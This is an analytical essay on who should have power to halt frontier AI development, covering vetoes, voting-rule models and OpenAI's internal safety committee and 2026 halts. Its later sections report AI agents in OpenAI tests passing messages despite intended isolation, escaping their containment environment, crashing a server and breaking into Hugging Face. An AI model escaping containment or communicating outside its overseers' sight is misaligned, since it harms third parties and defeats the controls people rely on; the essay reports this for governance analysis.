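# Who should hold the power to halt AI development: vetoes and decision authority in safety governance

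## The principle and what counts as a veto

In AI governance, a halt is a temporary or permanent stop to the training, internal use or release of an AI model. Some halts are voluntary, as when a company delays a release because test results worry its staff. Others are binding because a government or another body with legal power orders them. People are interested in halts because a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might do serious harm before anyone knows how to prevent it. People who share that concern still disagree about who should make the decision. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, know the most about these models and lose the most by stopping. Governments can compel a company to stop but depend on others for much of their information. Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or safeguards and report what they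 find, usually have no power to impose a halt.

For most of frontier AI's history, developers have decided for themselves whether to halt. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), complained that nobody in the US government could forbid a company to release an unsafe model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes a similar arrangement two years later, in which companies compete and everyone else trusts them to slow down. The US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an exception. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), some AI company executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that no company thought it could safely adopt alone. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge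 in the tech industry*, found that some leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

### The statement and the argument behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, AI that far outstrips human ability, would kill everyone if anybody built it under present conditions. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they call for a globally coordinated halt and say that experts in growing ever more capable AIs should not have "veto power over any of the efforts to shut their own work down". If a plan fails because Sam Altman of OpenAI, the head of Google or the people behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek say no, they write, then "it is no plan at all".

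They go much further than that. They write that something has gone wrong if the companies even get a vote, and their main advice to policymakers is to give the heads of AI companies no sway of any kind. Policymakers should instead take input from people who know how to make AI chips, build data centres and monitor foreign compliance. Someone could easily accept that a restricted party (the person, company or state whose activity a halt would stop) should have no veto and still want it to be consulted. The principle here is the narrower one about vetoes.

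The argument for it is mostly about a developer's position. A developer gains revenue, investment and standing by continuing. Its owners can lose what they put in, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Rodriguez points out that in every week one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a chief executive who wanted to stop might not be able to. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they argue, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and if he succeeded, some other developer would carry on.

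They also write on the same page that the executives of the top AI companies, as of 2025, did not seem to them honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with, and they make only a lukewarm exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They base this judgment partly on private dealings, which readers cannot check. The principle does not need this judgment and is stronger without it, because a rule based on the bad character of today's executives would lapse once someone better took the job, even though that person would face the same incentives.

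*Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the supplement by the same two writers, complicates this account. It calls the purely game-theoretic explanation of the race somewhat overdone and puts more weight on optimism and habituation to risk. It notes that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent and continued. This is partly a selection effect, not just a fault of individuals. Optimists are more likely to start such a company, so whoever ends up able to veto a halt will probably underrate the need for one, however honest they are.

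The argument is weakest on rivals. It explains why one company will not stop alone, but it applies much less to a halt that binds everyone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates this with invented numbers for two countries. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the other country does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may outweigh whatever you gain by winning. So a developer that would never stop alone might gladly accept a halt for all, and this is roughly what Amodei and Altman were saying in September 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected the heads of AI companies to object loudly to any plan that would work, a forecast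 that now looks too sweeping.

A veto could still do harm. Carlsmith also allows for an actor who thinks the risk isn't real, who would rush whatever the others did and refuse to join a general slowdown. A rule requiring everyone's consent would let that actor block the slowdown. It is also easier to support slowing down in general than to consent to a particular order on a particular day. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies' long record of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

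### Judging one's own cause

The principle is related to a much older legal maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one should be judge in his own cause". Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the fullest modern critique of the maxim, traces it to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. A chartered college of physicians in London claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the college's censors judges, ministers and parties at once.

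The self-interested judge in Bonham's Case was the body that did the stopping. The maxim therefore applies to a regulator, a rival company or a government that would profit from somebody else's halt as much as to a developer that rules on its own. The developer may fail to stop work that should have stopped (a missed halt), while the others may stop work that should have continued (a false halt).

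Madison (1787) gives the reason behind the maxim in *The Federalist 10*, one of the newspaper essays that argued for the new US Constitution. A man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison treats bias as certain and corruption as only likely, which is about right for AI executives too. He also refuses to rely on good character, since "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". But he concedes that when a legislature settles a law on debts, creditors and debtors are the parties and "must be themselves the judges", because there is nobody else. He gives up on removing the causes of partiality and tries to control its effects instead.

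Vermeule bases his critique on that kind of difficulty and calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Sometimes no impartial decider exists, so whoever gets the power will judge in their own cause. In AI, even a government, the natural candidate for a neutral party, has an interest in continuing if it is in a race. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States cannot pause because China will not.

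In other cases an impartial decider is available, but using one would take too much money or expertise, or sacrifice too much independence or speed. One of Vermeule's examples is a local tennis tournament that can afford referees only for the final rounds. In earlier rounds the players call the lines themselves, and their calls stay reasonably honest because each depends on the other's fairness. This works less well late in a match, when the points matter most and few remain in which to retaliate. Self-regulation by AI developers may well follow the same pattern, working tolerably for a routine two-week delay but least reliably for a halt that would make a company lose its lead.

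These objections damage the principle about vetoes less than one might expect, because the principle requires less than the maxim does. It requires only that the restricted party's refusal not settle the matter, which several deciders with different biases could satisfy without any of them being impartial. Vermeule's points about cost and expertise still apply, as does his warning that taking the decision away from an interested party is only one remedy among several. A rule-maker can also leave the decision where it is and raise the penalty for a bad one, or change the number of votes required.

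### Degrees of say

A party has a veto over a halt if it can prevent the halt by withholding its consent, whatever the others decide. Any lesser say is influence, which can be weak or strong.

Several roles rank below a veto. A restricted party that only *informs* hands over test results and answers questions. Outsiders can also provide information. According to Huamani, Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier companies, with offices, badges and laptops. They would monitor safety practices, but this access would give nobody the power to stop the companies. A party with a right to be *consulted* can insist on a hearing before the decision, though the decider may ignore what it hears. One that *drafts* writes text for others to adopt, such as the definition of the test result that triggers a halt. One that *votes* has one vote among several.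 One that *appeals* can ask another body to reverse a halt.

The order is rough, since whoever drafts the trigger may matter more than somebody with one vote in nine. Two of the degrees, a vote and a right to appeal, also become vetoes under certain rules. On a board of five where three votes order a halt, a company with one seat decides the outcome only when the other four members split evenly. If a halt needs four votes, two company seats can block it, and if it needs all five, one seat is enough. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution debated this problem in 1787. As Vermeule recounts, Madison proposed that each house of Congress should need two thirds of its members to expel one of them, so that a bare majority could not abuse the power. Another delegate, Morris, replied that a few men could then keep in someone who ought to be expelled. The right to appeal becomes a temporary veto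 if work continues until the appeal ends.

Writers on AI use "veto" for two opposite powers. When the Center for AI Policy wrote that only the big technology companies had a veto, it meant the power to stop a release, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean the power to prevent a halt. Which power a party holds depends largely on the default, meaning what happens while a decision is pending or disputed. A party that can block agreement can prevent a halt if work continues by default, but only a restart if work stops by default.

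### Vetoes without the name

A developer can hold a veto even if no statute uses the word, most obviously by controlling information. Suppose a regulator may order a halt only on evidence that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and only the developer runs the tests. The developer can then prevent the halt by not testing thoroughly. Vermeule describes the general problem that people with a stake in a decision have the greatest incentive to learn about it, so the best-informed party is often the least impartial. Disputes over mandatory outside audits are partly about who controls the evidence regulators rely on.

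Control over appointments works less visibly. Vermeule cites Arizona, which gave an independent commission the job of drawing its electoral districts. In 2011 the governor and the state senate fired the commission's chair, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. Such open clashes are rare, and Vermeule thinks the larger effect is that commissioners who can foresee one adjust in advance. A list of the commission's formal powers would not show this effect.

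Alexander Hamilton told the 1787 convention, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." He was arguing against letting the states pay members of the national legislature, but the remark applies equally to an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the developer it is testing. Thomas Hobbes, whom Vermeule also quotes, was harsher, saying that an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one.

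Delaying the date a halt order takes effect can also work as a veto. If a training run lasts ninety days and a halt order binds only after a hundred days' notice, the order is valid but doesn't stop the run. Anyone who can add the notice period, or fill it with requests for clarification, can block the halt without refusing consent.

A rough test for all four routes is whether the restricted party could lawfully keep the work going for long enough to matter if everyone else wanted it to stop. The answer will often be "partly", because control over information or appointments is seldom complete, so a hidden veto of this kind, unlike a written one, is a matter of degree.

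### What a halt stops, and when

A halt to release keeps a model from the public but leaves the developer free to use it. That gap matters more as companies use their models to build the next ones. It also matters for accidents, because a model can escape a company's own test environment before any release, and only a halt to internal use would reliably prevent that. In the summer of 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A halt to training prevents a more capable model from being created and doesn't affect people who use the current ones. Rodriguez stresses that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, ChatGPT would run as before. A party may have a veto over one of these halts and no say over another.

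The proposals also differ in timing. Under a licence, the developer may not begin without permission. Carlsmith favours something like this at the national level, where it would be illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certified that the developer had met clear safety standards. Under a stop order, the developer may begin without permission, and an authority has to intervene to halt the work. *Stop the AI Pause*, the R Street Institute's reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, argues for tools of the second kind. It argues that a pause would delay medical and energy research and help authoritarian rivals, and that existing powers, such as recalling defective products, can deal with actual problems as they arise.

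The choice determines whether work continues while the regulator is undecided. If a developer needs a licence, the work stops until the licensing body decides, so the developer has every reason to supply evidence. When work can go on unless an authority issues a stop order, the developer does best by supplying as little evidence as the law allows. Recall is also limited with AI, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot retrieve one that other people have already downloaded.

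### Six questions and two objections

Six questions bring out where a veto lies in any particular arrangement, whether in AI or in a field with longer experience of stopping dangerous work:

1. Who raises the alarm?
2. Who decides?
3. Whose consent does a halt need?
4. What is the default during a dispute?
5. Who lifts the halt?
6. Who appoints and pays the decider?

The third question identifies the written vetoes, and the others identify most of the rest. The fifth is easy to overlook. A company that can end a halt whenever it judges that the danger has passed can make the halt meaningless, even without the power to prevent it.

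A common objection to the principle is that developers know the most about their own systems, so a decider who shuts them out will make worse decisions. That is a strong argument for consulting developers and getting information from them, and regulators in some industries have gone further, delegating safety findings to manufacturers because of their expertise. But the argument doesn't by itself justify giving developers a veto, since a company can share what it knows without having the final say.

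The other objection is that governments may abuse a power to halt, using it to hurt a company they dislike or help one they favour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, that states already ban dangerous technologies, that one more ban would add little to their power, and that the treaties they want would also forbid governments to build superintelligence. This reply works better for a total ban than for a standing power to halt one company and spare another. Carlsmith supports restraint but still counts the concentration of power among his main concerns about it, especially when restraint has to be international and somebody must decide which work may go ahead.

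## How consent rules and interests change the decision to halt

A developer with a veto can cause missed halts, and an unaccountable government can cause false halts. A small model shows how each error arises and how large it can get. It starts with deciders who all want the right outcome but sometimes misjudge the case, then adds that they also have something to lose. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for AI.

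### Five disinterested judges

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz noted in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and that an organisation's structure affects how those errors combine. They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where one member's approval is enough. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), adds committees, where approval takes some number of votes between one and all.

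Treat a halt as the project, and suppose that k judges consider it independently. Each favours a halt with probability q if it is warranted and with probability f if it isn't. If all must consent, a warranted halt happens with probability qᵏ and an unwarranted one with probability fᵏ. If any one judge can order it, the probabilities are 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, because the halt fails only when all k judges decline. With five judges who are each right nine times in ten (q = 0.9 and f = 0.1), the results are:

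| Votes needed out of five | Chance of a halt when warranted | Chance of a halt when unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one suffices) | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 (all must consent) | 59% | 0.001% |

Each of five judges, deciding alone, would miss 10 per cent of warranted halts. If any of them can veto a halt, the group misses 41 per cent. If any of them can order a halt, the same error rate applies instead to cases where development should continue. Requiring three votes avoids most errors of both kinds.

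The best rule depends on how common and how harmful each kind of error is. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a simple majority is best when individuals are equally prone to both errors and an average project, approved without screening, would break even. In the table, raising the requirement from four votes to five lowers the chance of a warranted halt by 729 times as much as it lowers the chance of an unwarranted one. If cases that warrant a halt are as common as cases that don't, unanimity therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks a false halt is more than 729 times as bad as a missed one. Letting a single judge order a halt makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed halt is more than 729 times as bad as a false one, as a person who expects human extinction might well think. If a missed halt is twenty times as bad, the best rule is two votes out of five.

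### What the decider has to lose

Now suppose the judge is a developer. Halting costs it B. Continuing the work has a probability p of causing harm H, and the developer bears a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or injury to its own staff. If it considers only its own interests, it halts when p · s · H is greater than B. Let B be $10bn, s 5 per cent and H $1,000bn. The developer's share of the harm is then $50bn, so it halts only if p is above 10/50, or 20 per cent.

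Society loses more from a halt than the developer does, say $50bn, because customers and researchers go without the model. But society bears all of the harm, so its threshold is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. A regulator's threshold may be lower than society's. Officials who expect blame for a disaster, but not for delaying a useful product, might count the whole harm and only a tenth of society's loss from a halt, in which case they would halt at 0.5 per cent.

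At a risk of 15 per cent, continuing would cause society an expected $150bn of harm, while halting would lose it $50bn. The developer continues because it counts only $7.5bn of the harm against a $10bn loss from halting. At a risk of 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to $20bn, which is less than the $50bn society would lose by halting. The regulator still halts the work because it counts all $20bn of the harm but only $5bn of the loss.

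The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this kind of distortion on a smaller scale. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* uses the example of a hypothetical town that pays for road repairs out of property taxes and lets any resident order them. Each resident weighs his own benefit against his small share of the bill and ignores what everyone else pays.

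In these examples, the developer and the regulator both know p exactly, so neither has misjudged the risk. This weakens the argument that developers should have the last word because of their expertise, since knowing p more accurately would not lower a threshold of 20 per cent.

On these numbers, the developer's worst mistake costs more than the regulator's. When the risk is just below 20 per cent, the developer refuses a halt that would save society almost $150bn on balance. The regulator's worst mistake is to order a halt when the risk is just above 0.5 per cent, which wastes about $45bn. But the regulator may err far more often, since most models presumably carry a low risk. Removing the developer's veto and letting such a regulator order halts freely could easily make things worse.

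One remedy is to leave the decision with the developer but make it pay for more of the harm, an example of the heavier penalties Vermeule mentions. If s rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the developer's threshold would fall to 5 per cent, the same as society's. The developer would then have to be able to pay $200bn after a disaster, and few companies could.

Another remedy is to let interested parties vote but not decide alone. If the developer is one of the five judges in the case with a 15 per cent risk and always votes no, a unanimity rule never produces a halt. Under a three-vote rule, the other four judges still order one 94.8 per cent of the time. With two such developers this falls to 73 per cent, and with three it falls to zero. The overcautious regulator, which always votes yes, can stop every harmless project by itself if one vote suffices. Under a three-vote rule, it raises the chance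 of a false halt from 0.9 to 5.2 per cent.

Giving one developer a vote raises the chance of a missed halt from 0.9 to 5.2 per cent, which is a large increase if a missed halt means catastrophe. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger view that AI companies should not even have a vote, although a vote is still a much smaller problem than a veto.

### One developer that proceeds is enough

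In practice developers don't sit on a committee together, and one of them can prevent a general halt without any legal right to do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries, any of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that when any of several parties can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them.

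In the formal version, no agent is selfish or biased. Each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each agent acts if its own estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, at least one goes ahead about half the time.

A general halt works only if every developer stops, so when developers decide independently, it is as likely to succeed as a halt that needs unanimous consent. If five developers each recognise a warranted halt 90 per cent of the time, all five stop 59 per cent of the time. With ten developers, all of them stop 35 per cent of the time. Joint pauses that depend on every developer's agreement, which several people proposed in 2026, face this problem even if no developer has a financial reason to continue.

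A written veto has the same effect. Bostrom and colleagues extend the unilateralist's curse to cases where any one party can block a joint action, such as a United Nations Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The party with the least favorable view of the resolution decides whether it passes. If the resolution would halt AI development, that is the party most optimistic about continuing.

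"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that people who could each take an action alone become less willing to do so, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who wants to proceed should ask why nobody else has. If that doesn't settle the matter, those able to act could take a majority vote and abide by it. But the paper also warns that such a vote can be skewed in a project's favour, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among AI developers would have the same skew, since optimists are more likely to start AI companies.

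Voluntary restraint sometimes works. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But it had to last less than a year, and the scientists were giving up far less than a frontier developer's revenue.

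There is also a historical argument against conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that admission. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The curse is also more serious when nobody can undo the action, so the historical record is less reassuring for AI than for leaked documents.

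In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often reduce the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. A developer who relies on others to catch a dangerous model later is acting like the drug researcher, which is reasonable only if those others have the power to stop the model.

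### The price of everyone's consent

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make a serious case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent*. They distinguish external costs, which a person suffers because of what others do, from decision-making costs, which a person incurs by taking part in a joint decision. Only unanimity reduces external costs to zero, since anyone who expects to lose can refuse. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always want everyone's consent if there were no decision-making costs. The people who gain could compensate the people who lose. For example, residents who suffer from a factory's smoke could help pay for equipment that reduces it.

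Compensation would persuade the developer facing a 15 per cent risk to halt, even if it had a veto. Halting would cost the developer only $2.5bn on balance and would be worth about $100bn to everyone else, so a payment of $3bn would leave both sides better off.

But the developer has no reason to settle for $3bn. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that each party to a bargain hides what it would accept so that it can get a larger share of the gain. If five developers each have a veto, each can demand nearly the whole $100bn, because the others get nothing without its consent. Bargaining then takes time, and the work may continue in the meantime. Paying developers to stop would also reward whoever starts the most alarming project.

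Even a small departure from unanimity weakens holdouts. Some towns let a property owner depart from local planning rules unless 20 per cent of the neighbours object. A neighbour who holds out for a large payment has much less power there than he would under unanimity, because the owner can usually do without his consent. For the same reason, if four of five developers could bind the fifth, each would have less to gain from holding out.

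Buchanan and Tullock say that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision mattered. They add that nobody would rationally hand over important decisions to a single authority that might harm them. Developers can reasonably raise the same objection to a regulator that halts at 0.5 per cent.

However, Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity requires the consent of the whole group, whereas a developer veto gives a right of refusal only to the party that bears 5 per cent of the harm. The people who bear the other 95 per cent never consented to the risk. If a training run also needed their unanimous consent, it would probably never start.

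### Why the default matters

Those people's refusal has no effect because work ordinarily continues until somebody stops it. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) gives the example of the European Union, where for years every government in the Council of Ministers could block a law. The Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, introduced voting by qualified majority, meaning more than half but less than all. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

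Tsebelis doesn't think stability is good or bad in itself. He expects multiple veto players to keep budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one used to low deficits, such as Switzerland. More precisely, he notes that veto players protect the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo.

With the same evidence and the same unanimity rule, the five judges make opposite mistakes depending on whether they must agree to stop a training run or to let it begin. If they must all agree to stop a run, they stop 59 per cent of the dangerous runs and almost none of the harmless ones. If they must all agree to let a run begin, one doubter can prevent it, so they stop 99.999 per cent of the dangerous runs and 41 per cent of the harmless ones.

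Some vetoes can also be redundant. Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose position lies between those of the others makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose three developers agree on the level of risk but would halt when it reaches 10, 20 and 30 per cent respectively. If each can veto a halt, none can happen until the risk reaches 30 per cent. Removing the first two developers' vetoes would leave that threshold the same.

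Unlike in most legislative deadlocks, the danger can grow during a deadlock over halting AI, because developers can train more capable models under the same law. And if all five judges must agree to lift a halt, a single pessimist can prolong it after the other four want it to end.

### Independence, known harms and honest reports

The case for using several judges depends on them making different mistakes. Suppose that half the time five judges all follow the same test report, which is right nine times in ten, and otherwise they judge independently. Under a three-vote rule, the chances of a false halt and of a missed halt each rise from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent. If the judges always follow the report, every voting rule gives the same 10 per cent error rate as a single judge. Bostrom and colleagues similarly caution that majority votes reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.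 Five evaluators who all rely on the developer's own tests may therefore be little better than one.

The thresholds depend on the size of the harm, which nobody knows for AI. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the payoffs from good and bad projects are known. Armstrong points out that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on whichever theory a person prefers. If the true harm were $10,000bn instead of $1,000bn, society's threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the regulator who looked overcautious would have set the right threshold. If it were $250bn, society's threshold would be 20 per cent, the same as the developer's. An outsider who sees only a decider's threshold can't tell whether it reflects bias or an unusual estimate of the harm. It is therefore important for deciders to publish their reasons and for someone without the same interests to review them.

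Changing the rule may also change how people vote. Sah and Stiglitz assume each person's error rates are the same under every rule, but acknowledge that an organisation's structure generally affects when its members signal approval. A judge who knows that one vote will stop a company may hesitate to cast it, while one who expects others to block the halt can vote for it freely. So the 41 per cent rate of false halts when any one judge can order a halt is probably too high for judges who understand the rule.

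Developers have a more direct reason to misreport. If a regulator halts work when the reported risk reaches 5 per cent, a developer that privately estimates the risk at 12 per cent gains by reporting 4 per cent. A regulator who understands this will distrust every report of 4 per cent, including the true ones, and may start halting safe work.

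## Halts decided inside OpenAI and Anthropic

When a developer decides its own halts, there is no regulator it could mislead, and the people deciding can see test results the day they come in. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work more than once in 2026, without orders from any outside body. Both had written down in advance who could call a halt or what would trigger one. It is much easier to establish that the halts happened than that these written arrangements caused them.

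### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the company in November 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and investors had no vote. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

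The quarrel was about trust in Altman, not any particular model, so it is only indirect evidence about halts. Still, a valid board vote achieves little if the people it affects refuse to accept it. Many employees owned a stake in OpenAI, and a board that stopped a major training run would be asking them to accept a similar financial loss.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it reorganised the committee without him and appointed as chair Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer. Managers brief the committee on the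 safety tests for each major model, and it can delay a release until they address its concerns. According to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit, a Safety Advisory Group below the committee assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

The committee's powers became part of a public agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under both, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require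 safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The California agreement also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could work like a licence, which would be a stronger power than ordering a halt. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to do both in September.

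The gap matters most for training. Both agreements explicitly let the committee halt model releases, but they cover training only by implication, in the committee's general duty to oversee "model development and deployment". A committee with a broad approval right could presumably block a dangerous training run before it began, while one with a narrow right might have to wait until the model was ready for release.

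The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members from among its own directors, and it set out the committee's powers in a written resolution in September 2024. It also appoints and can remove the company's directors, which formally gives the nonprofit control of the company. But in September 2026 every director except Kolter sat on both boards. They included Altman, who therefore had a say in who sat on the committee that could stop his company. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. By September it had instead added two directors to both boards, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

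The attorneys general tried to address the conflict of interest directly. OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Directors must in effect count all of the harm, not just the company's share. The rule is good but hard to enforce, because a director can sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead.

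The committee also depends on the company for information. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what staff and resources the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

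The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay to models twice and had held up others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. The testimony leaves open what would happen if management resisted a request, which is where the board failed in 2023.

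Neither attorney general can order a halt under these agreements or make the committee order one. California can take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco for breaking its agreement. Under that agreement, the committee "will continue to have" its power over releases, so abolishing that power would presumably be a breach. The nonprofit has to give California advance notice of other material changes to the committee's authority, but doesn't need the state's consent.

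### OpenAI's halts in 2026

From May, AI agents in OpenAI's tests were passing messages to each other on an improvised board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills but advised that stopping the test "was not required", and OpenAI did not halt it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

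In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". People outside OpenAI could not have stopped the test because they did not know about it. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone had warned the committee beforehand.

Five halts followed:

| What OpenAI stopped | Who found the problem | How the halt ended |
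|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Parts of the development and release of its model Astra | OpenAI's own tests | On 1 September OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
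| Training of its most capable models, from 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI restarted it on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI still listed it as a model it was holding back on 18 November |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that score well. It is risky because the model may need tools, which let it act on other computers. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that right after the Hugging Face incident it had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume after checking it. The two-week pause and the delay to the largest run were additional measures. All of these measures concerned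 training and internal use, where the committee's written powers are vaguest, so the committee might not have been able to stop the work that management stopped.

The halt to Astra came from a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule this out for Astra, and announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed development before it had proof, as one would want a cautious decider to do. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra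 model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The framework was less help in deciding when to continue. It did not list the safeguards that a Critical model needs, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had still not added them by 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that the large training run had already restarted. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising, and OpenAI had at least applied a standard that it had not yet written down.

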